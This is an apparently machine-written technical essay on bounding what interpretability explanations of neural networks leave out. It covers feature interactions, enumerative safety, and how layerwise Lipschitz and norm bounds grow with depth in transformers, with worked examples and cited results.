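# Bounding the effect of what a neural network explanation leaves out

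## What an explanation leaves out and what a bound would have to say

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the details of those steps. An explanation of a network describes some of its parts and how they combine, precisely enough to predict the output. Explanations of large networks are partial, and the unexplained part is everything they omit, including their own approximation errors. Bounding the effect of the unexplained part means proving a limit on how far it could move the output from the explanation's prediction.

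The problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts someone as understanding a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". It divides the work into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do, and testing the descriptions. Omissions cause trouble in testing because a description can pass every test on one set of inputs and still omit a part that matters on another. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires a valid explanation to yield testable predictions, but also warns that explanations that look plausible at first may turn out to be incomplete, or to correspond to nothing inside the model.

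### Networks, features and circuits

A network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. One common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a network computes inside its layers are its activations, and we can treat a list of them as a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions.

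Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention layers move information between token positions. Blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from the residual stream and add their results to it. A final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

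Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the activations that each stand for one property of the input. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns a dictionary of such features. It rewrites an activation vector h as

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

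where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (zero for nearly all of them), and e is the error the dictionary fails to capture. A crosscoder does the same for several layers at once with a single shared set of features. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that, according to some explanation, produces a given behaviour.

### The prediction and the remainder

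Let f(x) be the network's output on input x and E(x) the explanation's prediction. Then

f(x) = E(x) + R(x)

where R(x) is the remainder. As algebra this is trivial, since R(x) is simply whatever makes the equation true. The hard part is finding out how large R(x) can get.

Some of the remainder comes from components that the explanation leaves out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a dictionary of up to 10 million features. On prompts that the original model predicted correctly but without high confidence, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's half the time. To study a single prompt, they added the missing error back as a fixed quantity, which makes the outputs match exactly on that prompt. The error appears in their diagrams as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but have no inputs and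 no interpretation. On one disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

Besides the error nodes, the explanation leaves out why the model attended where it did, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. The researchers also prune their diagrams to make them readable. In one example, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered a completeness score (roughly, how much of the input to the important nodes the diagram accounts for) from 0.87 to 0.70.

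The remainder has another source, which would persist even if the dictionary had no error at all. Suppose a researcher measures what each feature does when it is the only one present, and predicts the output by adding up these separate effects. Let g be the rest of the network, from the activation vector to the output, and let s be the sum of all the feature terms zᵢdᵢ. The remainder then splits exactly:

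R(x) = [g(s + e) − g(s)] + [g(s) − E(x)]

The left bracket is the effect of what the dictionary missed. The right bracket is the interaction between features, meaning the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. It is usually nonzero because networks are not linear, though it would be zero if g were linear up to a constant. The left bracket also depends on s because the missing error e can interact with the described features, so measuring e alone does not determine the size of its effect.

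*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) divides the error in a similar way, layer by layer, as part of a proof about a model's performance. Some of the error at each layer comes from the layer before, and some arises because the proof approximates the layer, which acts on all the features together, by a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. The paper treats the size of that second error as a measure of how much the features interact.

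### An interaction in one neuron

A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Take two features with strengths x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, feeding a neuron that computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

With both features off, the neuron gives 0. With x₁ alone at 1 the sum is −0.5, and ReLU turns that into 0. The same goes for x₂ alone. With both at 1 the sum is 0.5 and the neuron gives 0.5. A researcher who switches on one feature at a time sees no effect from either, and predicts no effect from the pair. The interaction is

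0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5

that is, the output with both features, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither.

The size of the missed effect depends on the neuron's output weight. It is 0.5 with a weight of 1 and 50 with a weight of 100, but the single-feature tests give the same results in both cases.

Testing in the other direction gives a different wrong answer. Ablation means replacing a component's activation with another value, often zero, to see what changes. With both features on, ablating either x₁ or x₂ alone to zero lowers the neuron's value by 0.5. The two effects add up to 1.0, twice the true joint effect. Testing pairs would fix both mistakes here, but a neuron computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5) stays at zero for every pair and responds only when all three features are on. Similar examples can be built for any number of features.

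Real dictionaries contain combinations of this sort. *PolySAE* (2026), which adds products of features to a sparse autoencoder, found that a "coffee" feature and a "star" feature together pick out text about Starbucks, a meaning that neither feature carries alone. This finding is about how the model represents text and does not measure how much the pair changes the model's output.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured the effect on output directly. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then fitted a model that only adds up single-feature effects and measured the share of the variation it failed to explain. (For the neuron above, this share would be one third if each feature were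 on half the time, independently of the other.) The typical share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though often small, such as about 2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. It was much larger, at 64%, when they combined 16 published steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to activations to change behaviour. Adding the effects of pairs to the fitted model reduced this to 39%.

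The small values are encouraging, but only for typical combinations of features. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets, and Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them per prompt in their main experiments. If exactly one subset had a drastic effect, a sample that small would include it less than 1% of the time.

### Checking features one at a time

The main reason to want a bound on what an explanation leaves out is safety. Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that people concerned with safety want claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs. He suggests that a complete set of features might let researchers cover all of a model's behaviour by enumeration. This hope is called enumerative safety. In its simplest form, researchers would list every feature, check each for danger, and conclude that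 the model is safe if none is dangerous. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

The conclusion does not follow even from a complete list. In the neuron above, each feature passes the check alone, but the two together fail it. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes a related objection that listing a model's features is not enough to understand the model, especially if the list leaves out how the model uses them. Its example is a loop counter in a program, which has a clear job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. One can make sense of the counter only by understanding the program around it.

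The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model can have a worrying feature without being dangerous. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, but cautions against treating their mere existence as evidence of how dangerous models are. It suggests that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits these features take part in.

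A bound on the remainder R(x) would supply the missing step. Suppose f(x) is the model's score for some dangerous action, and the model takes the action only when the score exceeds a threshold T. Checking the features gives us information about E(x), but that isn't enough to rule out the action. If we can also prove that R(x) is never more than B for any input in some stated set, then the model won't take the action on any input in that set where E(x) + B is below T.

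### What fixes the meaning of a bound

A number for B means little until one knows what it covers. The neuron shows how much can change. Give it an output weight of 10, and suppose the explanation describes only x₁ and predicts an output of 0. The unexplained part is x₂. Suppose further that each feature equals 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and that in the available data the two are never on together. All of the following are then true of the same neuron:

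| Values allowed for x₂ | Worst case or average | Size of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual value on each input in the data | Worst case | 0 |
| Its value on another input, drawn at random | Average | 0.0005 |
| Its value on any other input in the data | Worst case | 5 |
| Any number from −3 to 3 | Worst case | 25 |

The first row describes the network's behavior only on the data, so it does not cover a new input that turns on both features. One can always get such a result without an explanation of the network, by running it on every input in a finite set and recording what happens, but the result then covers only those inputs.

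The middle rows use values that x₂ does take, but in combinations that the data may not contain, as resampling tests do. The average result of these tests looks reassuring because the bad combination comes up only once in ten thousand draws, so the average is misleading for a component that matters only in rare cases. The last row allows values that might never occur on any input. Pessimal ablation is a worst-case test that sets the unexplained part to the most harmful value in a permitted set, so its result depends heavily on how broad that set is.

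The choice of output measure also matters. Suppose the neuron adds to the logit of a wrong answer, and the right answer's logit is higher by 6. A remainder of at most 5 cannot change the model's answer, but a remainder of 25 could. In terms of accuracy on this one input, the first limit guarantees 100% and the second guarantees only "at least 0%". The second is a vacuous bound, which means it is true but too weak to exclude anything of interest.

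Experiments on language models more often use loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. They report loss recovered, the share of the gap between a baseline's loss and the model's loss that closes when only the explained features are kept. Suppose the model's loss is 3 and zeroing a whole layer raises it to 5. If keeping only the explained features in that layer gives a loss of 3.4, the loss recovered is 80%. Loss recovered is an average over many tokens, so it can be high even when the explanation fails badly on a few of them.

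### Norms and Lipschitz constants

Proofs that cover every permitted value usually rely on two measures of size. The norm of a vector is its length, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has operator norm 3. If we know only that the unexplained part has norm at most 2, then multiplying it by this matrix gives a vector with norm at most 6. The result would have norm at most 1 if the unexplained part lay along the second coordinate, but we can't know its direction from the norm alone.

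The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to functions that are not linear. It is the smallest number K such that two outputs never differ by more than K times the difference between their inputs. The neuron with output weight 10 has a Lipschitz constant of 10 with respect to x₂, so moving x₂ from 0 to 1 can change the output by at most 10. When x₁ is 0 or 1, the actual change is at most 5, because the output stays constant until x₂ is large enough to bring the neuron to its threshold. The Lipschitz bound is larger because it applies the steepest slope to the whole movement, including the part below the threshold.

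A factor of two is harmless in one neuron, but the slack can grow very quickly with depth. An error that enters a layer with Lipschitz constant K can be K times as large when it leaves, and each further layer multiplies it again. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses Lipschitz constants this way to carry errors from layer to layer, and reports that with current crosscoders the error terms are so large that the bound for a full model is vacuous.

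## Why layerwise norm bounds grow exponentially with depth

A layerwise bound follows an explanation through the network one layer at a time and limits how far its predicted activations can have drifted from the real ones. Let fₗ be the function that layer l computes, so that the real activations after that layer are aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁). Let bₗ be the activations that the explanation predicts at the same point. The accumulated error is the distance between them,

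eₗ = ‖aₗ − bₗ‖

where the double bars stand for the norm.

### The recursion

To get from eₗ₋₁ to eₗ, consider what the real layer would produce if someone fed it the explanation's values, namely fₗ(bₗ₋₁). The distance from aₗ to bₗ can't be longer than a detour through this third point, so

‖aₗ − bₗ‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(bₗ₋₁)‖ + ‖fₗ(bₗ₋₁) − bₗ‖

The left part of the detour compares the same layer on two inputs that lie eₗ₋₁ apart. If the layer has Lipschitz constant Kₗ, this part is at most Kₗeₗ₋₁. The right part is the explanation's own mistake about layer l, given the values it had going in. Call its upper limit dₗ. Then

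eₗ ≤ Kₗeₗ₋₁ + dₗ

The network and the explanation start from the same input, so e₀ = 0. Applying the rule three times gives

e₁ ≤ d₁

e₂ ≤ K₂d₁ + d₂

e₃ ≤ K₃K₂d₁ + K₃d₂ + d₃

and for n layers the pattern continues:

eₙ ≤ d₁K₂K₃⋯Kₙ + d₂K₃⋯Kₙ + … + dₙ

Each layer's new error appears once in the bound, multiplied by the constants of all later layers. A layer that the explanation describes exactly adds no new error, but its constant still multiplies the error from earlier layers.

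The same argument applies outside interpretability. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive the same sum for any pipeline in which approximate stages replace exact ones, and note that the argument doesn't depend on dimension or even on continuity. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) also splits a network's error into what each layer introduces and what it inherits. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived an earlier version to find out how much damage faulty or imprecise neurons could do. Their factor for each layer, which is cruder than an operator norm, is the number of neurons times the largest weight times the steepest slope of the activation function. With 100 neurons, a largest weight of 0.1 and a slope of 1/4, an error could grow by a factor of 2.5 per layer.

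The size of a feature dictionary's reconstruction error gives eₗ directly, not dₗ. Researchers measure this error on inputs they have run, so they don't need the recursion for those inputs. A proof that must cover inputs nobody has run does need it, and dₗ must then hold for every value of bₗ₋₁ that could arise. The proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* has this form, with one extra term because its explanation already approximates the input.

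The triangle inequality can also use the explanation's version of the layer, applied to the real activations, as the intermediate term. The layer's new error is then conveniently measured at real activations, and the error from earlier layers is multiplied by the explanation's Lipschitz constant instead of the network's. A simple explanation might have a smaller constant, but the constants still multiply from layer to layer.

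### Twelve layers and forty-eight

If every layer has the same constant K and adds the same error d, the sum is nd when K = 1 and otherwise

d(Kⁿ − 1)/(K − 1)

With d = 0.01 per layer, the bound comes out as follows:

| Constant K of each layer | 12 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 41 | 2.8 × 10¹² |

When K is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off at d/(1 − K), which is 0.1 in the top row. When K is exactly 1, the errors simply add up. When K is even slightly above 1, the total grows exponentially. The bound for K = 1.1 is less than twice the bound for K = 1 after 12 layers, but 20 times as large after 48.

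The bound is proportional to d, the new error at each layer, so a dictionary that makes every layer's description ten times as accurate divides the bound by ten. At K = 2, a little over three extra layers cancel that gain. To guarantee a final error below 0.1 after 48 such layers, d would have to be below about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, close to the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1.

Errors in the early layers contribute most to the bound. In the 12-layer case with K = 2, the error from layer 1 is doubled eleven times and accounts for half of the bound, and layers 1 to 3 account for seven eighths. The best way to lower this bound is to improve the description of the earliest layers, even if the later layers have larger errors.

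### Residual connections

Since transformer blocks add their results to the residual stream, a layer has the form x + h(x), where h is an attention or MLP block. Let C be the block's Lipschitz constant. For any two inputs x and y,

‖x + h(x) − y − h(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ (1 + C)‖x − y‖

The layer's constant is therefore at most 1 + C, because the stream carries an error forward unchanged and the block can add up to C times that error. This is an upper bound, although *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the constant itself. For example, the block h(x) = −x has C = 1 but cancels its input, so the layer's constant is 0. A layer reaches the bound when its block copies its input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that this block also has C = 1 and doubles the stream at every layer.

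So the row for K = 1.1 in the table describes residual blocks with a constant of only 0.1, and the row for K = 2 describes blocks with a constant of 1. The formula 1 + C gives 1 only when C = 0, in which case the block's output does not depend on its input. A 12-layer transformer normally has 24 blocks, because each layer has one for attention and one for the MLP. If every block has C = 1, the 24 factors of 1 + C multiply to 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

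Changing the architecture can slow this growth. Newhouse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average,

((n − 1)/n)x + (1/n)h(x)

where n is the number of layers. The constant is now at most 1 + (C − 1)/n. If C = 1, it is 1 at any depth. If C = 2, the product over n such steps stays below e, about 2.7, however large n becomes. But C itself need not stay fixed as the network gets deeper. The constant of an attention block depends on how large the activations are, and the limit on the activations also has to pass through every layer. Newhouse and colleagues could not reach high performance with blocks held to C = 1, and once they relaxed that constraint their bounds again rose rapidly with depth.

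A more basic difficulty is that some components of ordinary transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Layer normalization divides activations by their standard deviation, and Qi and colleagues show that it can magnify a difference without limit as that standard deviation approaches zero. Standard attention also has no finite constant that holds for all inputs. A proof must therefore restrict the activations to a region where the constants are finite. That region must contain the explanation's values as well as the real ones, so the proof needs some bound on the error before it can compute the constants that limit the error. Newhouse and colleagues avoid part of the problem by removing layer normalization and bounding the size of the activations first.

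### Directions that do not line up

For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix and then applies ReLU, the operator norm of the matrix is a valid value of Kₗ, since ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. Multiplying these norms across layers gives a valid upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch an error, but the bound can be far too high for a particular network.

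Take two layers with diagonal matrices. The matrix diag(10, 0.1) multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and diag(0.1, 10) does the reverse. Each has operator norm 10, so the norms multiply to 100. Applied one after the other, the matrices leave every vector unchanged:

diag(0.1, 10) × diag(10, 0.1) = diag(1, 1)

The product has norm 1. An error of (0.01, 0) becomes (0.1, 0) after one layer and returns to (0.01, 0) after the next, while the bound allows it to reach 1. With six such pairs in a row, the bound on the network's norm is 10¹², although the actual norm is still 1.

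Non-diagonal matrices behave similarly. Each has an input direction that it stretches most and an output direction to which it maps that input, called its top singular vectors. Multiplying the layers' norms gives the true maximum stretch only if each layer's output direction matches the direction that the next layer stretches most. Otherwise, the next layer stretches that output by less than its norm, and the product is too large. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call the product of two layers' norms "overly pessimistic" because perfect alignment is unlikely in practice.

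Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, worked out the size of this slack in an idealized case. They assumed very wide layers, each with one dominant direction that is random and independent of those in the other layers. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, because the positive and negative terms in their dot product almost cancel. But ReLU can switch off individual neurons, and in the worst case it removes exactly the negative terms. The remaining positive terms add up to 1/π, about 0.32, so each activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π. For five weight matrices with four activation layers between them, the total reduction is a factor of nearly 100.

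That correction is large, but the bound still grows exponentially with depth. Twelve layers of norm 10 would have a bound of about 3.4 million instead of 10¹². *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that real layers are not independent. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018) proves that the standard training method aligns the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers in networks without activation functions. The product of norms stops being pessimistic exactly when these vectors align. This doesn't settle what happens in transformers, but it makes it risky to assume that misalignment will keep errors small.

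Residual layers can be misaligned too. Suppose the stream has twelve coordinates, and each of twelve blocks outputs a copy of a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Each layer then doubles one coordinate and has constant 2, so the layerwise bound is 2¹² = 4096. But the whole network doubles each coordinate only once, so its true constant is 2.

Errors from different layers may also cancel, but the recursion adds their lengths as if they all pointed the same way. A Lipschitz constant that holds for all possible inputs covers many that never occur. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) gives this, besides misalignment, as a reason why the product poorly estimates how a network behaves on data.

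### Why the norms alone allow nothing better

Despite this slack, no formula that uses only K₁, …, Kₙ and d₁, …, dₙ can give a smaller bound, because some network with those numbers has exactly the error that the recursion allows.

The network is easy to build. Let each layer multiply every coordinate by Kₗ and then apply ReLU, and give it an input whose coordinates are all positive. ReLU then changes nothing. Let the explanation be too high at every layer by a vector of length dₗ, always in the same positive direction. An error of size eₗ₋₁ leaves the layer with size Kₗeₗ₋₁ and the new error adds to it in full, so

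eₗ = Kₗeₗ₋₁ + dₗ

exactly, at every layer. Any formula that returned less would be false for this network. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui make the same kind of argument for a single layer of neurons. They show that their limit on faults is tight by letting the neurons with the largest weights fail, on an input that drives those neurons close to their maximum output.

A bound is tight in this sense if it is the smallest that holds for every network with the same layer norms. The layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) each have norm 10, and so do two layers that each multiply every input by 10. Applied in sequence, the first pair stretches inputs by a factor of 1 and the second by a factor of 100, but a proof that uses only the norms can't give a bound below 100 for either pair.

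The norms also don't determine whether an error is large compared with the network's own activations. For example, a network might have twelve layers with K = 2, d = 0.01 and initial activations of length 1. If every layer doubles all coordinates, the final error is about 41, but the activations grow to length 4096, so the explanation is off by only 1%. The layers have the same norm if each is instead diag(2, 1). With the real activations along the second coordinate and the explanation's errors along the first, the final error is again about 41, but the activations still have length 1, so the explanation is useless.

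A better bound therefore has to account for how the actual weights combine. The simplest way is to multiply the matrices before taking the norm, which gives the correct answer of 1 for the diagonal pair. This is harder with ReLU between the matrices, because the combined effect depends on which neurons are on, and twenty neurons have about a million on–off patterns. Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two weight matrices, so no efficient method works for all such networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

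Upper bounds are easier to get, and Scaman and Virmaux improve on the product of norms by checking how well neighbouring layers line up, as do Barsbey and colleagues. But comparing neighbours isn't always enough. If a layer that leaves its input unchanged sits between diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), the three layers together still have norm 1. The middle layer lines up perfectly with the stretched direction on either side, however, so Scaman and Virmaux's pairwise method gives 100, the same as the product of norms. A proof can capture the cancellation only by using all three matrices at once. In a deep network the relevant weights may be many layers apart, and an explanation can help a proof to the extent that it identifies which of them to combine.

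## How large the norm bounds are for trained networks

Published Lipschitz bounds for trained networks range from below 2 to 10²⁶⁴. Some are proved limits on how sensitive a network can be, but others are only the steepest slope a search found.

### Global, local and sampled constants

A global constant holds for every pair of inputs, while a local constant can be much smaller because it only has to hold for pairs inside a stated region. For the networks discussed here, the constant on a convex region equals the steepest slope in that region, where the slope at a point is the operator norm of the network's derivative there. Computing the slope at sampled points and keeping the largest gives only a lower bound on the constant, because the samples may miss the steepest point.

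The earlier neuron, 10 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), is off at the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the data contain only these inputs, the largest sampled slope is 0. The local constant within a distance of 0.35 of each point is also provably 0, because the neuron can't switch on that close to the data. But the global constant is about 14.1, the slope when the neuron is on and both features increase equally. Using the sampled slope as the global constant would wrongly imply that the neuron never affects the output.

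Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that an earlier method, which estimates local Lipschitz constants from randomly sampled gradients, scales well but doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

They also show that if the right answer's logit leads every other logit by m, and L is a true upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, no change to the input shorter than m/(√2 × L) can alter the network's answer. With a lead of 6 and L = 10, that length is 0.42. The same rule applies to an error in the middle of the network if L is an upper bound for the remaining layers, so an explanation's omission cannot change the answer if the error it causes there is shorter than this length.

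### Products of norms and pairwise estimates

Scaman and Virmaux compared the product of the layers' norms with their pairwise method for neighbouring layers. They also searched for steep slopes directly.

| Network | Product of norms | Pairwise estimate | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two input numbers | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 layers, two input numbers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
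| 4-layer digit classifier | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 10-layer digit classifier | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |
| AlexNet | 36 million | 5.5 million | not reported |

For the networks with two input numbers, a fine grid of points covers the input space well enough to approximate the true constant. The product of norms is about 5 times too large at four layers and over 1,100 times too large at ten. The pairwise method reduces the ten-layer factor to 144.

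Sampling is unreliable even for these small networks. In the ten-layer network, the grid found a slope of 17.1, but the steepest slope at any data point was 10.0, and a randomized search reached only 5.8. A grid is impossible for an image or an activation vector with hundreds of coordinates.

For AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a constant of 36 million and a lead of 6, the rule above guarantees that the answer stays the same only for changes shorter than about 10⁻⁷. The pairwise figure for AlexNet is smaller, but it isn't a strict bound. The exact method tries every on–off pattern of the neurons between two layers, which is feasible only up to about 20 neurons per layer. For larger networks, Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search, which Fazlyab and colleagues point out may underestimate the constant. Scaman and Virmaux leave open whether AlexNet's true constant is near these numbers.

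Lipschitz constants are also used in generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a network does on new inputs than on its training data. Scaman and Virmaux list the spectral-norm bounds of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) among those that depend critically on the Lipschitz constant (the spectral norm is the operator norm used here). If the product of norms replaces that constant, any slack in the product also loosens the generalization bound. Even a small generalization bound would apply only to average error on inputs like the training data, so it couldn't rule out a large remainder on one rare input.

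### Semidefinite bounds

Fazlyab and colleagues developed a method, LipSDP, that can take all the layers into account at once. It doesn't track which neurons are on. It uses only the fact that the slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by u and its output by v, then v lies between 0 and u, so

v(u − v) ≥ 0

Let Δx and Δy be the changes in the network's input and output. The method looks for the smallest ρ, and a nonnegative weight λᵢ for each neuron, such that

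‖Δy‖² + 2 Σ λᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all values of Δx and the vᵢ, including values that no real ReLU could produce. In a real network the sum is never negative, so ‖Δy‖ is at most √ρ‖Δx‖, and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

For the matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) with ReLU between them, the weights 0.01 and 100 give ρ = 1. The resulting bound of 1 is exact, while the product of norms is 100. The bound stays at 1 if a layer that leaves its input unchanged is added between the two, but the pairwise method then gives 100. A version of LipSDP that needs less computation uses the same weight for every neuron in a layer and gives about 50 for the original pair.

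Computing time rises quickly with width. For a single hidden layer, the version with one weight per neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000, which is roughly the width of one MLP block in the smallest GPT-2. Fazlyab and colleagues also computed a bound for a network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes, but only by cutting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds. Misalignment between the pieces inflates the bound, just as it does between single layers.

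On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than the competing methods. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that these bounds nearly equal the true Lipschitz constants, because the bounds are close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. They treat that norm as a lower bound, but with ReLU it can exceed the true constant, so the comparison doesn't show how tight the bounds are for ReLU networks. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2.

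More seriously, the most accurate version of LipSDP can give invalid bounds. This version adds constraints that couple pairs of neurons. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample, a network that approximates a cosine. The network's true Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the coupled version allows arbitrarily small bounds. The other two versions don't use the coupling, so the counterexample doesn't affect them.

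Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's one large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) continues in this direction.

Another approach is to train networks so that a simple bound is small. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) does this for digit classifiers, with ten target bounds between 10 and 100. It lists dead neurons and rescaling among the weaknesses of the product of norms. A dead neuron never switches on, but its weights still count towards the norms. Rescaling means multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by some factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, which changes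 the norms but not the network's output. In the diagonal pair above, undoing the rescaling turns both matrices into the identity and reduces the product of norms from 100 to 1.

### Attention

LipSDP requires activation functions that act on one number at a time, so it doesn't directly cover attention, which multiplies activations by one another. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average over the tokens in the sequence. To compute the weight on another token, the layer multiplies each of the two tokens' vectors by a learned matrix, takes the exponential of the dot product of the results, and divides it by the sum of all such exponentials.

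Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation has no finite global constant. Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to see why. Let their values be t, r and −r, and set all the learned weights to 1. The output for the first token is

(t·exp(t²) + r·exp(tr) − r·exp(−tr)) / (exp(t²) + exp(tr) + exp(−tr))

At t = 0 all three tokens get weight 1/3, and the slope with respect to t is

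(1 + 2r²)/3

The slope is 1 when r = 1, 67 when r = 10 and 6,667 when r = 100. It grows without limit because a tiny change in t shifts attention from one distant token to the other. In the general case, Kim and colleagues show that the slope contains the variance of the tokens, which also has no upper limit.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove a finite bound for tokens whose vectors have length at most r. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, give it for one attention head and n tokens as

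√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖²r⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where V is the matrix that computes the values to be averaged and A combines the two matrices behind the dot products. If both have norm 1 and there are 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 122 for r = 1 and 11,000 for r = 10.

The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens. To see how this can happen, suppose every token attends only to the first one. Moving the first token by δ then moves all n outputs by δ, and the combined change has length √n × δ. Castin and colleagues show that growth at this rate is unavoidable up to a certain sequence length. For longer sequences, Meyer and colleagues give a bound that doesn't depend on n:

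‖V‖ × (1 + 3‖A‖r²) × exp(2‖A‖r²)

With both norms equal to 1, this is about 30 for r = 1, which is better than 122, and about 2 × 10⁸⁹ for r = 10.

Kim and colleagues propose changing the architecture instead. Their attention uses the squared distance between tokens in place of the dot product, and it has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs. This can't provide a bound for an existing transformer that uses dot-product attention.

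### Layer normalization

With a small constant ε added for numerical stability, layer normalization turns an activation vector y into

(y − mean)/√(variance + ε)

For a vector with the two coordinates s and −s, the mean is 0 and the variance is s², so normalization changes the first coordinate to s/√(s² + ε). The slope of this function at s = 0 is 1/√ε. With the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵, normalization makes a small error near s = 0 about 316 times as large.

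In longer vectors, a small error that leaves the mean and variance unchanged grows by a factor of 1/√(variance + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁵, that factor is about 1 when the variance is 1, and 95 when it is 0.0001. A proof must use the smallest variance possible in the region it covers. If it has no lower limit on the variance, it must use a factor of 1/√ε at every normalization. Hahn and Rofin (2024) show in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that bounds of this kind scale as ε to the power −L/2 for L layers with one normalization each. For 12 layers and the same ε, this is 10³⁰.

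Some of this amplification is real rather than slack in the bound. Hahn and Rofin consider parity, which is whether a string of bits has an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so a network that computes parity must be sensitive to every bit. They prove that, with fixed weights, the average squared amplification from layer normalization must grow with the length of the string, so no valid proof could give a small constant for such a network.

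### Transformers trained to have small constants

Newhouse and colleagues limited the Lipschitz bound of transformers throughout training. They removed layer normalization, averaged the residual connections, and divided the attention scores by the dimension d of the vectors being compared instead of the usual √d. Dividing by d gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as its inputs have size at most 1.

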